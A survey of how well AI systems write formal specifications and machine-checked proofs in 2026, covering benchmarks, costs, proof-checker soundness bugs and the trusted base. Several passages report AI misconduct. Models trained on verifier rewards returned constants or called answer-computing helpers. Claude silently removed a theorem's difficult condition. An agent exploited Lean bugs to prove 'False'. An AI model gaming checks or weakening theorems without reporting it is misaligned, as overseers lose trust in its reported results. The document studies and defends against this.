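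Ma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real bug reports and feature requests for large Python projects. The model was given the report and the code and had to write a specification for the change. Three AI auditors then looked for faults in it. Depending on the verification tool, 46.0 to 61.4 per cent of the specifications passed. The most common fault, found in 42.5 per cent of cases on average, was leaving out part of the required behaviour. A real repair often changes several functions, and the model might describe one perfectly and omit the others.

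The experiment also measured how much a good specification helps. Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0 per cent of the 500 issues without a specification, and between 83.8 and 85.6 per cent when it first wrote its own. When it was given a correct specification, it resolved between 94.0 and 96.2 per cent. Part of this gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the figure to 88.2 per cent. The system that wrote the supplied specifications had also seen the correct repair and its tests, an advantage that a new project would lack, although Ma and colleagues screened the specifications for leaked solutions.

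A model may also have to write a specification for code that contains a fault. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this by giving models a requirement and a faulty program. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct specification in 26.02 per cent of cases. The faulty program failed verification against nearly all of its specifications that compiled, as it should, but only about a third of those specifications were correct. Rejecting a faulty program is therefore weak evidence that a specification is correct.

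None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Serbanuta and colleagues did use the newer Claude Opus 5.5 to restate 239 of the VeriContest specifications in another formal notation, and their checks found none of the restatements wrong. But the model started from formal specifications, so experts had already decided what each one should require.

### Accepted proofs with little to prove

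A verifier proves that a program meets its specification, which may require very little. Vempaty and colleagues measured this on programs written by Claude Opus 4.7. They reproduced a 2025 method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it and a tool translates it into Python. They then counted an accepted proof as linked to a separate specification if at least one of its postconditions named a predicate or function defined in that specification. The last two columns of the table give shares of the accepted samples.

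| Set of exercises | Samples the verifier accepted | With any postcondition | Tied to a separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1,640 samples) | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset (2,280 samples) | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (10,550 samples) | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7 per cent of the accepted samples had no postcondition. For these, Dafny still proved basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops, but nothing general about its answer. The programs did contain examples of correct answers, but Dafny assumes that these hold during verification and tests them only when the program runs. Dafny's acceptance was therefore not a good reason to think that a program was right. Most of the programs were right, though, since 92.6 per cent of all the HumanEval samples passed the basic tests.

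Vempaty and colleagues attach several caveats to the 1.9 per cent. A proof that fails their check may still be meaningful, because a postcondition such as *r* = 2*x* can be all a task needs, even though it names nothing defined elsewhere. Some proofs that pass may be worthless because the predicate they name is always true. They also copied the 2025 method's prompt, which included an example with no postcondition, and the model followed that example. They therefore blame the practice of reporting only the verifier's acceptance rate, rather than the method. They tested only one model, and they can't separate the prompt's influence from the model's. The share of samples with any postcondition is easier to interpret, and it is also small.

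Their own system, VCG, rejects every component that lacks the link. They ran it on two sets of problems in Rust and then ran hidden tests on the fully verified programs. On one set, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.48 per cent), and on the other, 229 of 1,545 (14.82 per cent). Such failures could result from a specification that leaves out part of the task, but also from an error in the translation to Rust, a fault in the tests or a lack of time or memory. Vempaty and colleagues therefore treat the failures only as a proxy for bad specifications. A lack of time or memory is a serious possibility, because it caused every failure among Breen and colleagues' verified programs.

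Hidden tests can also miss a bad specification, because a correct program may come with a very weak one. In the second set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (40.7 per cent) also passed VeriContest's checks on the specification itself. The other 781 outnumbered the programs that failed the hidden tests by more than three to one.

Weak specifications do more damage when developers use the verifier's result as a training signal. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned a reward for each program that the verifier accepted. Where the postcondition was weak, the model sometimes wrote a program that returned a constant. In other tasks, the postcondition used a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model's program called that function.

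When a trusted specification already exists, a system can check that the submitted file preserves it. Breen and colleagues' system compares the file with the original and requires every original precondition and postcondition to be there. It also rejects commands that make Dafny accept a claim without proof. A reviewing model then looks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a predicate so that it is always true. These checks protect the original specification from tampering, but they can't repair a weak one.

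### Trying the specification on known answers

A more direct check is to run the postcondition on outputs known to be right or wrong. For the maximum of [5, 3, 7], it should accept 7 and reject everything else. The first draft above accepts 0, so trying 0 exposes its fault. The second draft rejects 0, 3 and 5, and only an output above 7 exposes its fault. The check therefore depends on which wrong outputs somebody thinks to try.

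Xie and colleagues automated this check with a tool called Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a program that accepts or rejects an output. To get wrong outputs, they introduced faults into correct programs and altered correct outputs. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The specification did not require each position to be either −1 or at least zero, so it accepted the answer −9 and −8. The tool found 60 postconditions that were too weak, all of which experts had already reviewed.

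Post2Exe could convert 85 per cent of the postconditions. It can't convert a condition on every whole number, for example, because no program can try them all. Serbanuta and colleagues met a similar limit when they ran their restated specifications on the benchmark's tests. They could check 658 of the 1,007. For 134 of the others, a condition ranged over too many values to try, and for 169 the tests did not finish. AI agents reviewed those 169 one by one but only a sample of the 134.

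This method also needs answers that people already trust. The competition problems came with accepted solutions, which could produce thousands of such answers. For a program an AI system has just written, the reviewer may have to work out the right answers by hand, and may not think of cases such as the empty list.

### Comparing two versions

Another option is to have a model write the specification twice and compare the results, on the assumption that two independent attempts are unlikely to contain the same error. Dai and colleagues show how this can fail. One exercise asks for the last position in a list where an element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications that a model wrote for it, 5 were correct and 8 made the same mistake of always allowing −1, so a majority vote would have chosen the mistake.

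To address this, Dai and colleagues construct two formal notations for each task, designed so that the model can't reuse the structure of one answer in the other. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. On harder exercises, the accepted specifications that allowed all the correct answers rejected 96.2 per cent of faulty programs, compared with 78.3 per cent for the best alternative method. But if the English text is ambiguous, both versions may rest on the same wrong reading.

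Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested the idea on entry requirements for clinical trials, such as limits on age or blood pressure. One model turned the text into a specification, another wrote a program from the same text, and Dafny checked whether the program matched the specification. When GPT-4.1-mini played both roles, the two matched for 59.3 per cent of the documents. With the newest pair, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, they matched for only 34.4 per cent. Some of the disagreement came from the study's design, because one role had to follow the wording literally and the other had to infer what the doctors meant.

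In an earlier version of the test, both models received the same ready-made list of facts, and 50 of 52 documents passed on the first attempt. That agreement meant little, because any error in the list would have appeared in both models' output. In the main test, a reviewer can at least use disagreements to identify which documents to read, though not to determine which version is right.

### Reading the specification

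A person can also read the specification without the code and ask whether it describes what they want. Only this check can draw on knowledge nobody has written down, such as what a hospital means by an "adult". Reviews of this kind do find errors. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark whose makers reviewed its specifications themselves and judged about one in ten too weak, and roughly another one in six a poor translation of the task.

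Readers also miss errors, as the 60 weak postconditions in VeriContest show. These made up about 6 per cent of the collection, and others may remain. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in formal specification rated model-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions. The students judged how clear and accurate the specifications seemed, so their ratings don't show how many faults they would have caught.

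Some faults lie outside the lines a reader is likely to study. In *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026), which tests how well AI systems prove specifications that people wrote, the translation from Rust to Lean replaces the computer's rounded decimal numbers with exact ones. A theorem may then look right and be proved even though rounding makes the real program give a slightly different answer. Li and Wang also had an AI reviewer look for unusual cases that would make a theorem trivially true or impossible to prove.

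People and models also tend to see what they expect in a specification. Amster and colleagues' tool addresses this by having one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second compare the translation with that requirement. In one case the requirement was to remove the first element of a list. The translation described a list without its last element, which made the error in the specification obvious.

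They tested the tool on 362 Dafny specifications, 182 of which were faulty but had passed Dafny's verifier. The tool missed 5.5 per cent of the faulty specifications and wrongly flagged 8.3 per cent of the correct ones. A single model that saw the requirement and the specification together wrongly flagged 20 per cent and missed about twice as many faults. The tool's advantage nearly disappeared when they used a stronger model as the judge and gave the single model the same background information. All of the specifications were short enough to read at a glance, unlike those of a large program.

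## How well AI systems now write the proofs

Once a specification exists, somebody has to prove that the program meets it. In 1996 this step depended heavily on human help. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems could prove most small programs correct for a dollar or two each and were starting to do the same for parts of real software.

### Propose, check, revise

A model's first attempt at a long proof often fails, so the model works in a loop. It receives the program and the theorem, writes a proof and submits it to the checker. If the proof fails, the checker reports where, and a proof assistant can also show what remained to be proved at that point. The model then revises the proof and tries again until it succeeds or its budget runs out.

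Serbanuta and colleagues built a system that gives an agent three hours and 40 official checks for each theorem. Between checks, the agent can run Lean on scratch copies any number of times. It may fill in only the proof, and the theorem and program must match the original file byte for byte. An accepted proof must pass again in a fresh copy of the project.

Without such a lock, a model may change the theorem instead of proving it. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a case in which Claude could not prove part of a statement and removed the difficult condition without reporting it. The change was noticed only during work on a later theorem.

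Language models also invent facts, which a reader of ordinary prose may overlook. If a model cites a lemma (an intermediate result) that doesn't exist, the proof checker reports an error. The model may state the lemma in its own proof, but then it has to prove it. However, Lean lets users mark a gap with the word "sorry" or declare a new axiom, which needs no proof. Serbanuta and colleagues' system therefore lists every axiom that a finished proof depends on, and rejects the proof if it finds any beyond Lean's three standard ones.

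*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to split theorems into lemmas. A false lemma can make the main theorem look easy, because anything follows from a contradiction, such as the claim that a list is empty but has more than zero items. The system therefore tests each lemma on random inputs and discards the whole split if any lemma fails. This testing only saves time, since a false lemma could never pass the final check. In March 2026 the model proved 62.0 per cent of 427 theorems about programs.

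Models can now also find many of the loop invariants that Necula and Lee had to write by hand. One VeriContest program reverses the digits of a number. It keeps the digits it still has to process in *cur* and the reversed digits so far in *res*. For 123, the pair (*cur*, *res*) goes through these values:

(123, 0) → (12, 3) → (1, 32) → (0, 321)

Let rev(*x*, *a*) be the number that results from moving the digits of *x*, last digit first, to the end of *a*. Leaving aside numbers whose reversal is too large to store, the specification requires the program to return rev(123, 0). The invariant that Claude Opus 5.5 found says that neither number is negative and that

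rev(*cur*, *res*) = the required answer

This is true at the start, and moving one more digit doesn't change the value of rev(*cur*, *res*). At the end *cur* is 0, so *res* must be the answer. Opus 5.5 wrote the whole proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in about two minutes, using three official checks.

### VeriContest before and after

In VeriContest, published in May 2026, Xie and colleagues found that writing proofs was much harder for models than writing code. They gave ten models a program with its specification and asked for a proof in Verus. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on its first attempt for 13.95 per cent of the problems.

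In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every problem in the collection. They translated the 1,007 programs and their specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the most expensive cost $5.67. With three agents working in parallel, the whole run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792.

The two results are not directly comparable because the second used a newer model and a different verifier, and it allowed repeated attempts. The agents also had tools, worked examples and access to proofs that the checker had already accepted. To see how much these differences mattered, Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

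| Test | Model | Verifier | Checks allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | GPT-5.5 | Verus | 1 | 13.95% of problems |
| Lean run | Claude Opus 5.5 | Lean | 40 per theorem | All 1,325 theorems |
| Rerun of the original task | Claude Opus 5.5 | Verus | 10 per problem | 49 of 50 problems, 18 of them on the first attempt |

On the first attempt, Opus 5.5 solved 18 of these 50 problems (36 per cent), more than twice GPT-5.5's rate on the full set. The newer model therefore probably accounts for part of the improvement, but repeated attempts raised the total from 18 to 49. Opus 5.5 may also have seen some of the Verus proofs during training, because they had been public since May. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed before the October run, although knowing a Verus proof might have helped the model find an invariant. Serbanuta and colleagues developed the Lean-based verifier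 and so had an interest in the outcome, but anyone can recheck the proofs.

Cheaper models can do much of this work too. In a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in all 43 attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at medium effort for about 50 cents each. Serbanuta and colleagues then repeated the full run with GPT-6 Luna, another inexpensive model, and used Opus 5.5 only when Luna failed. Luna proved 1,146 of the theorems, and the recorded cost fell to $643.

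### How much the feedback helps

DafnyBench, a test from 2024, contains 782 verified programs stripped of the invariants and other hints that Dafny needs. A model has to put back enough hints for each program to pass. The original study reached a success rate of 68.0 per cent by simply letting the model retry after seeing error messages. By 2026, a system called DafnyPro had raised this to 86.2 per cent, partly by using a library of hints that people had collected.

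Breen and colleagues had no such library. Their system, which also keeps notes on lessons from earlier attempts, reached 88.9 per cent with GPT-5.5 and 92.7 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a single attempt, the two models scored 54.6 and 68.5 per cent, so Gemini 3.1 Pro without feedback did about as well as the 2024 system with feedback. Most of the gain over a single attempt came in the first five rounds.

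The task is harder when the model has to write the program as well as the proof. On Breen and colleagues' own set of competition problems, GPT-5.5 solved 11.6 per cent on the first attempt, while their full system solved 56.4 per cent. The full system solved 28 per cent of the hardest 50 problems.

Newer systems solve nearly all the problems in several other tests. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses Claude Fable 5 and whose agents can pass parts of a proof to other agents. A helper returns only its result, such as a proved lemma or a counterexample, so its failed attempts don't use up the first agent's limited working memory. The hardest proofs involved more than 300 helpers. The system proved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. For each of the 189 programming tasks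 in a collection called Verina, it proved either the statement or its negation.

Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder test from programs they had translated from Rust into Lean. Proofs about such programs must handle details that textbook algorithms ignore, such as numbers that exceed 32 bits. The system proved 52.7 per cent of 2,000 statements, with a limit of 30 minutes for each.

This looks much worse than the VeriContest run, which also used programs translated from Rust. The time limit probably explains little of the difference, because nine in ten of the VeriContest proofs took less than nine minutes. The statements may matter more. Experts reviewed the VeriContest specifications, whereas a model wrote Ganguly and colleagues' statements and was instructed to make some of them false, so some of the unproved statements may have had no proof.

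### From exercises to real software

Real software has many parts that must work together. In *P³*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 108 open-source libraries. In a library that manages settings, for example, looking up a stored value must return that same value, and a more specific setting must override the default. With up to three hours and $30 per task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote correct programs and proofs for 74.6 per cent of the Verina exercises but only 22.2 per cent of the libraries.

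Part of this gap comes from how the test counts success. A library has 4.8 theorems on average, and the model gets credit only if it proves them all. If it proved each one independently with a probability of 74.6 per cent, it would complete about

0.746^4.8 ≈ 24 per cent

of the libraries. Theorems about the same code are not really independent, so the calculation is rough. But it shows that a low score for whole libraries is compatible with proving most of the individual theorems. A producer who must prove everything before delivery would still fail on most of them.

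The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* also reported weak early results on a test from a real cryptography library. Among newer tests, *VerusWeave* (2026) covers repairing proofs about concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time, and *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) covers proofs about the designs of real systems.

Models do better on large proofs when an expert guides them. In February 2026, Paraskevopoulou used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on CertiCoq, a compiler that translates programs from Rocq's language into C or WebAssembly. One step names every intermediate result. Paraskevopoulou had tried to prove by hand that this step preserves a program's meaning, but set the proof aside because it was too complex.

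Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proof in about 96 hours, sometimes working for hours without supervision. The proof was 7,783 lines long, compared with 5,294 for the proof of a closely related step, which had taken experts several months. But the experts had to invent the method, while Claude could use their proof as a template. When Claude first tried to complete the abandoned proof, it repeated itself without making progress. It succeeded after Paraskevopoulou told it to start again from the template, explained some of the reasoning in plain language and chose which parts it should work on next. Paraskevopoulou also corrected two commands by hand. The project's total hours of human work are unknown because Paraskevopoulou did not record them.

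In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026), an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 wrote an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V processor family without human help. It produced 1,859 lines of verified Rocq in less than 30 minutes. The agent also wrote the specifications, so the value of the proofs depends on whether it understood the requirements. A second run, with Dafny instead of Rocq, did not finish in the same time. Rocq showed the agent what remained to be proved, while Dafny often reported only that its solver had timed out. One run with each tool can't establish which is better in general.

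Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). Security properties cover less than full functional correctness, but the libraries are already in use.

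Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports that AI models, with expert guidance, produced a proof about a complete program running on Linux. This proof also covers the machine code that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

### The cost compared with seL4

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel and one of the best-known examples of verified software. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, recount, the original proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. This works out at about 435 lines of verified code per person-year. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by Paraskevopoulou, gives a figure of about three person-years for CompCert, a verified compiler for C.

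| Project | Who wrote the proofs | Size | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | People | About 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years |
| CompCert | People | 42,000 lines | About 3 person-years |
| CertiCoq, earlier step | People | 5,294 lines | Several months |
| CertiCoq, later step | Claude Opus 4.6 with expert guidance | 7,783 lines | About 96 hours |
| VeriContest in Lean | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,325 proofs | About 35 hours and $1,792 |

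Together, the 1,007 VeriContest programs contain more code than seL4. Half of them have at least 33 lines each, which already makes more than 16,000 lines. But they are separate puzzles, and a proof about one never depends on another. In a kernel, almost any function can damage data that the rest relies on, so the proof needs invariants that hold across the whole system. Finding these invariants was part of the 20 person-years spent on seL4.

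At the pace of the CertiCoq proof, 200,000 lines would take about 100 days. This estimate is optimistic because no earlier kernel proof could have served as a template for seL4's, and line counts from different proof assistants are only loosely comparable. AI-written proofs also tend to be longer.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model small enough to run on a company's own computers, and it proved 51.67 per cent of 660 important seL4 theorems. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in another seL4 test. In both cases, people had already written the theorems and much of the supporting material. The results are therefore better evidence of how well AI can maintain such a proof than of how well it can create one from the C code alone.

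Human work still accounts for part of the cost when AI systems write the proofs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a blog article about a study by Tobias Philipp, describes an agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software with proofs. Supervising the agent cost about 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand would have, but the proofs did not rule out several critical defects.

### When the program changes

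A proof covers one version of a program, and developers change programs often. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) tested whether proofs still work when a change affects only how the code is organised. They created 458 variants of Verina programs, used Lean to confirm that each variant behaved exactly like the original, and then ran the old proof on it.

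Moving part of a program into a separate helper function broke most proofs. After such structural changes, only 4.3 per cent of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with 13.3 to 26.8 per cent of the proofs from three specialised AI models. A typical proof begins by replacing the program's name with its definition. If that definition is now only a call to the helper, the next step fails because the code it applies to is inside the helper.

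Many of these failures were easy to repair. Mandiga and Li tried to fix broken proofs by changing one name, which worked for 51 of the 54 human proofs and 58 of the 85 AI proofs. They tested older open models on short programs, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. The comparison with people is also limited because the human proofs were written only to show that the original exercises were correct.

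A broken proof of this kind only causes a false alarm at an acceptance gate, since the program still meets its specification. A new proof for a short program may cost about a dollar. One change to a large system could break many connected proofs, and Mandiga and Li's experiment does not measure the cost of fixing them.

### Mathematics that nobody has time to read

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Thakker (2026) reports in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* that the Lean verification took 17 hours. People had traditionally needed about 40 hours to put one textbook page into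 a form a computer could check.

The next month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI dates the proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the following day. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP with a Lean version, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). VP ≠ VNP means that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers. *ProofVMM* (2026) cites a Lean verification of the Riemann hypothesis produced by the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative.

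A proof checker can confirm such results long before mathematicians have understood them. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 150 days. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a mathematician's attempt to check the proof on an ordinary computer, which ran out of memory. The check succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

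Checkers are improving as well. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a new one for Lean and proved it consistent under heavy expert supervision. It can check Lean's entire mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

People still have to find out what each proof establishes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. A sign error has since led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that had no Lean code. A proof checker would normally expose this kind of mistake.

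Some theorem statements take far more effort to read than others. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in about one line of Lean. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement of that theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the difficult definitions, and considered the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that they were right.

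## What a valid proof does not guarantee

A program can have the right specification and a valid proof and still fail, because the proof relies on assumptions about the logic, the tools and the machine, any of which may be wrong. These assumptions and the specification make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to guarantee that the program works as intended. The table lists the layers besides the specification.

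| Layer | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Proof checker | It rejects every proof that breaks a rule of the logic |
| Axioms | The statements that the logic accepts without proof do not contradict each other |
| Translation into logic | The program described in the logic behaves like the source code |
| Compiler | The machine code behaves like the source code |
| Libraries and operating system | They do what the proof assumes when the program calls them |
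| Hardware | The processor carries out each instruction as the proof describes it |

Some proofs avoid a layer. A proof about machine code, for example, does not depend on a compiler.

### Faults in the proof checker

A soundness bug is a fault in a proof checker that lets someone prove a false statement. The usual test, according to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), is whether the checker can be made to accept a proof of "False". Every statement follows from "False", so one such bug is enough to prove anything.

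The proof checker Lean had several soundness bugs in 2026, meaning bugs that could let it accept a proof of a false statement. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean accepted the disproof only because its kernel skipped a check on part of certain definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False" and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

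The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but that version had an unrelated fault that let the disproof through. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), the kernel's fault also affected Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for proofs from untrusted sources.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that independent checkers are worth the memory they need. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to help find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, so a second checker has yet to expose a false theorem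 that people believed. A second checker also helps less if it copies the first. The checker lean4lean had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its developer had ported that part of the code from it.

How much these faults matter depends on who writes the proofs. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, points out that a false result passes the checker only if the AI-written proof is wrong in a way that happens to match an unknown fault in the checker. Cook thinks it far more likely that people have proved the wrong statement. This is a good argument about accidental errors, but training that rewards a model for every accepted proof favours anything the checker accepts, including a proof that exploits a fault. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet on this question, in which one bettor expects such training to produce models that cheat in Lean.

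Current models can find these faults. The Lean project credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with discovering another of July's soundness bugs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that a later release fixed three soundness issues found through adversarial testing with AI, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to write two different proofs of "False".

Since October 2026, Lean's users have been able to recheck a project with the official kernel and four others. One of the four is the kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent. That proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but a fault in Lean's compiler could still make the compiled kernel give wrong answers. De Moura reports that Joachim Breitner therefore used AI to translate this kernel into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions go through different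 compilers, which are unlikely to share a fault.

### What the axioms add

A faultless checker would still be useless if the rules of the logic contradicted each other. Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC, the standard set theory on which most of mathematics rests, remains consistent with the added assumption that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", a kind of extremely large infinite set. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved a closer link in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. Lean can prove any given statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when that extended set theory can.

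Proofs of safety need less from the axioms than many other proofs do, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* shows. Let Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*) mean that program *P*, started on input *x*, breaks the safety rule at step *s*. The program is safe if

∀ *x* ∀ *s*: ¬Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*)

Suppose the logic proved that program *P* never breaks the rule, but *P* does break it on some input *x*₀ at step *s*₀. Running *P* on *x*₀ for *s*₀ steps would show the violation. The same calculation can be written as a proof in the logic, so the logic would also prove Viol(*P*, *x*₀, *s*₀), which contradicts the first result. A consistent logic therefore never proves that an unsafe program is safe, provided that Viol describes the program correctly.

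Some proof commands add an axiom. One Lean command lets a proof rely on the output of compiled code, which means assuming that the whole compiler is correct. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that known faults in code generation have led to proofs of "False" in this way. The system that Serbanuta and colleagues built for VeriContest rejects proofs that use this command.

### From source code to a running program

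Lean can't directly check proofs about a program written in Rust or C, so a tool or an AI system first has to describe the program in Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues tested their translation by running 19,555 test cases in both languages, and every result agreed. But the cases came from only 105 of the 1,007 programs. For the other 902, confidence in the translation depends on the tools that produced it.

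*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes a larger project, in which Claude Opus 5.5 is copying the main Python interpreter into Lean function by function. One function calculates how many numbers a range contains. In the original C code, unsigned 64-bit numbers start again from zero when they pass their largest value, so the Lean copy uses versions of addition and subtraction that do the same. If it used ordinary whole numbers, a theorem could be true of the copy and false of Python. The agents test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they try to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviews the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16 per cent of the interpreter and its libraries.

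The finished program also runs on top of other software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a verified version of zlib, which compresses data. The tester fed it many random inputs and found a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program accesses memory past the end of a storage area. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs use, and the proof did not cover the runtime.

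Supporting software can also mislead the person who reads the checker's verdict. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reports a bug in the function that Lean uses to split text. The bug made a nonsensical proof of a few lines appear on screen with the marks of a successful check, though the kernel was not at fault.

The last layer is the processor. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a chip design in which Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the design files. A separate solver checks that these files match a description of the circuit in the hardware language Verilog, and that the description matches the final list of gates and wires. Lean could not check those two steps because no public tool could import Verilog in general into Lean. A manufacturing defect could still make the physical chip differ from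 its design.

### Where testers found faults in verified software

Two studies tested verified software and recorded which layer each fault was in.

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 faults in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested, including the verified compiler CompCert, silently produced wrong code at some point.

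In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined the verified systems IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers and has to cope with crashes and lost messages. The rules that keep the computers in agreement, called the protocol, are notoriously hard to program correctly.

| Software | Where the faults were | Number |
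|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Unverified front end, which reads the C code | 6 |
| CompCert | Description of the processor | 2 |
| CompCert | Verified optimiser | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Three distributed systems | Verification tools | 3 |
| Three distributed systems | Specifications | 2 |
| Three distributed systems | Protocols | 0 |

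The testers also made CompCert crash a few times. One of the six front-end faults affected the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison should return 1, but CompCert's code returned 0. It had in effect compared the values as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into a very large value. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the verified part of the compiler to cover such conversions.

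The other two faults came from a detail missing from the description of the processor. One kind of instruction has only 16 bits for a certain number, and the description omitted that limit. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that no processor of that type could carry out. A later tool rejected these instructions, so they never ran.

The testers spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and found no faults in its optimiser. This is striking because the other compilers had more faults in their optimisers than in any other part. Optimisers accounted for 49 of the 79 faults that the testers reported in GCC and 75 of the 202 in LLVM, both widely used compilers.

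Ordinary assumptions can fail, as they did in the distributed systems. Verdi's connecting code assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. Chapar's servers accepted duplicate messages, so an old update could overwrite a newer one, and a client could see a reply without the message it answered. Of the 11 faults in connecting code, 9 made a server crash or hang. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts and none of these 11 faults.

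One of the three tool faults was in a program that ran IronFleet's verifier on each file and read its report. If the solver behind the verifier crashed, the program did not detect the crash message and reported that the file had passed, whatever the file contained.

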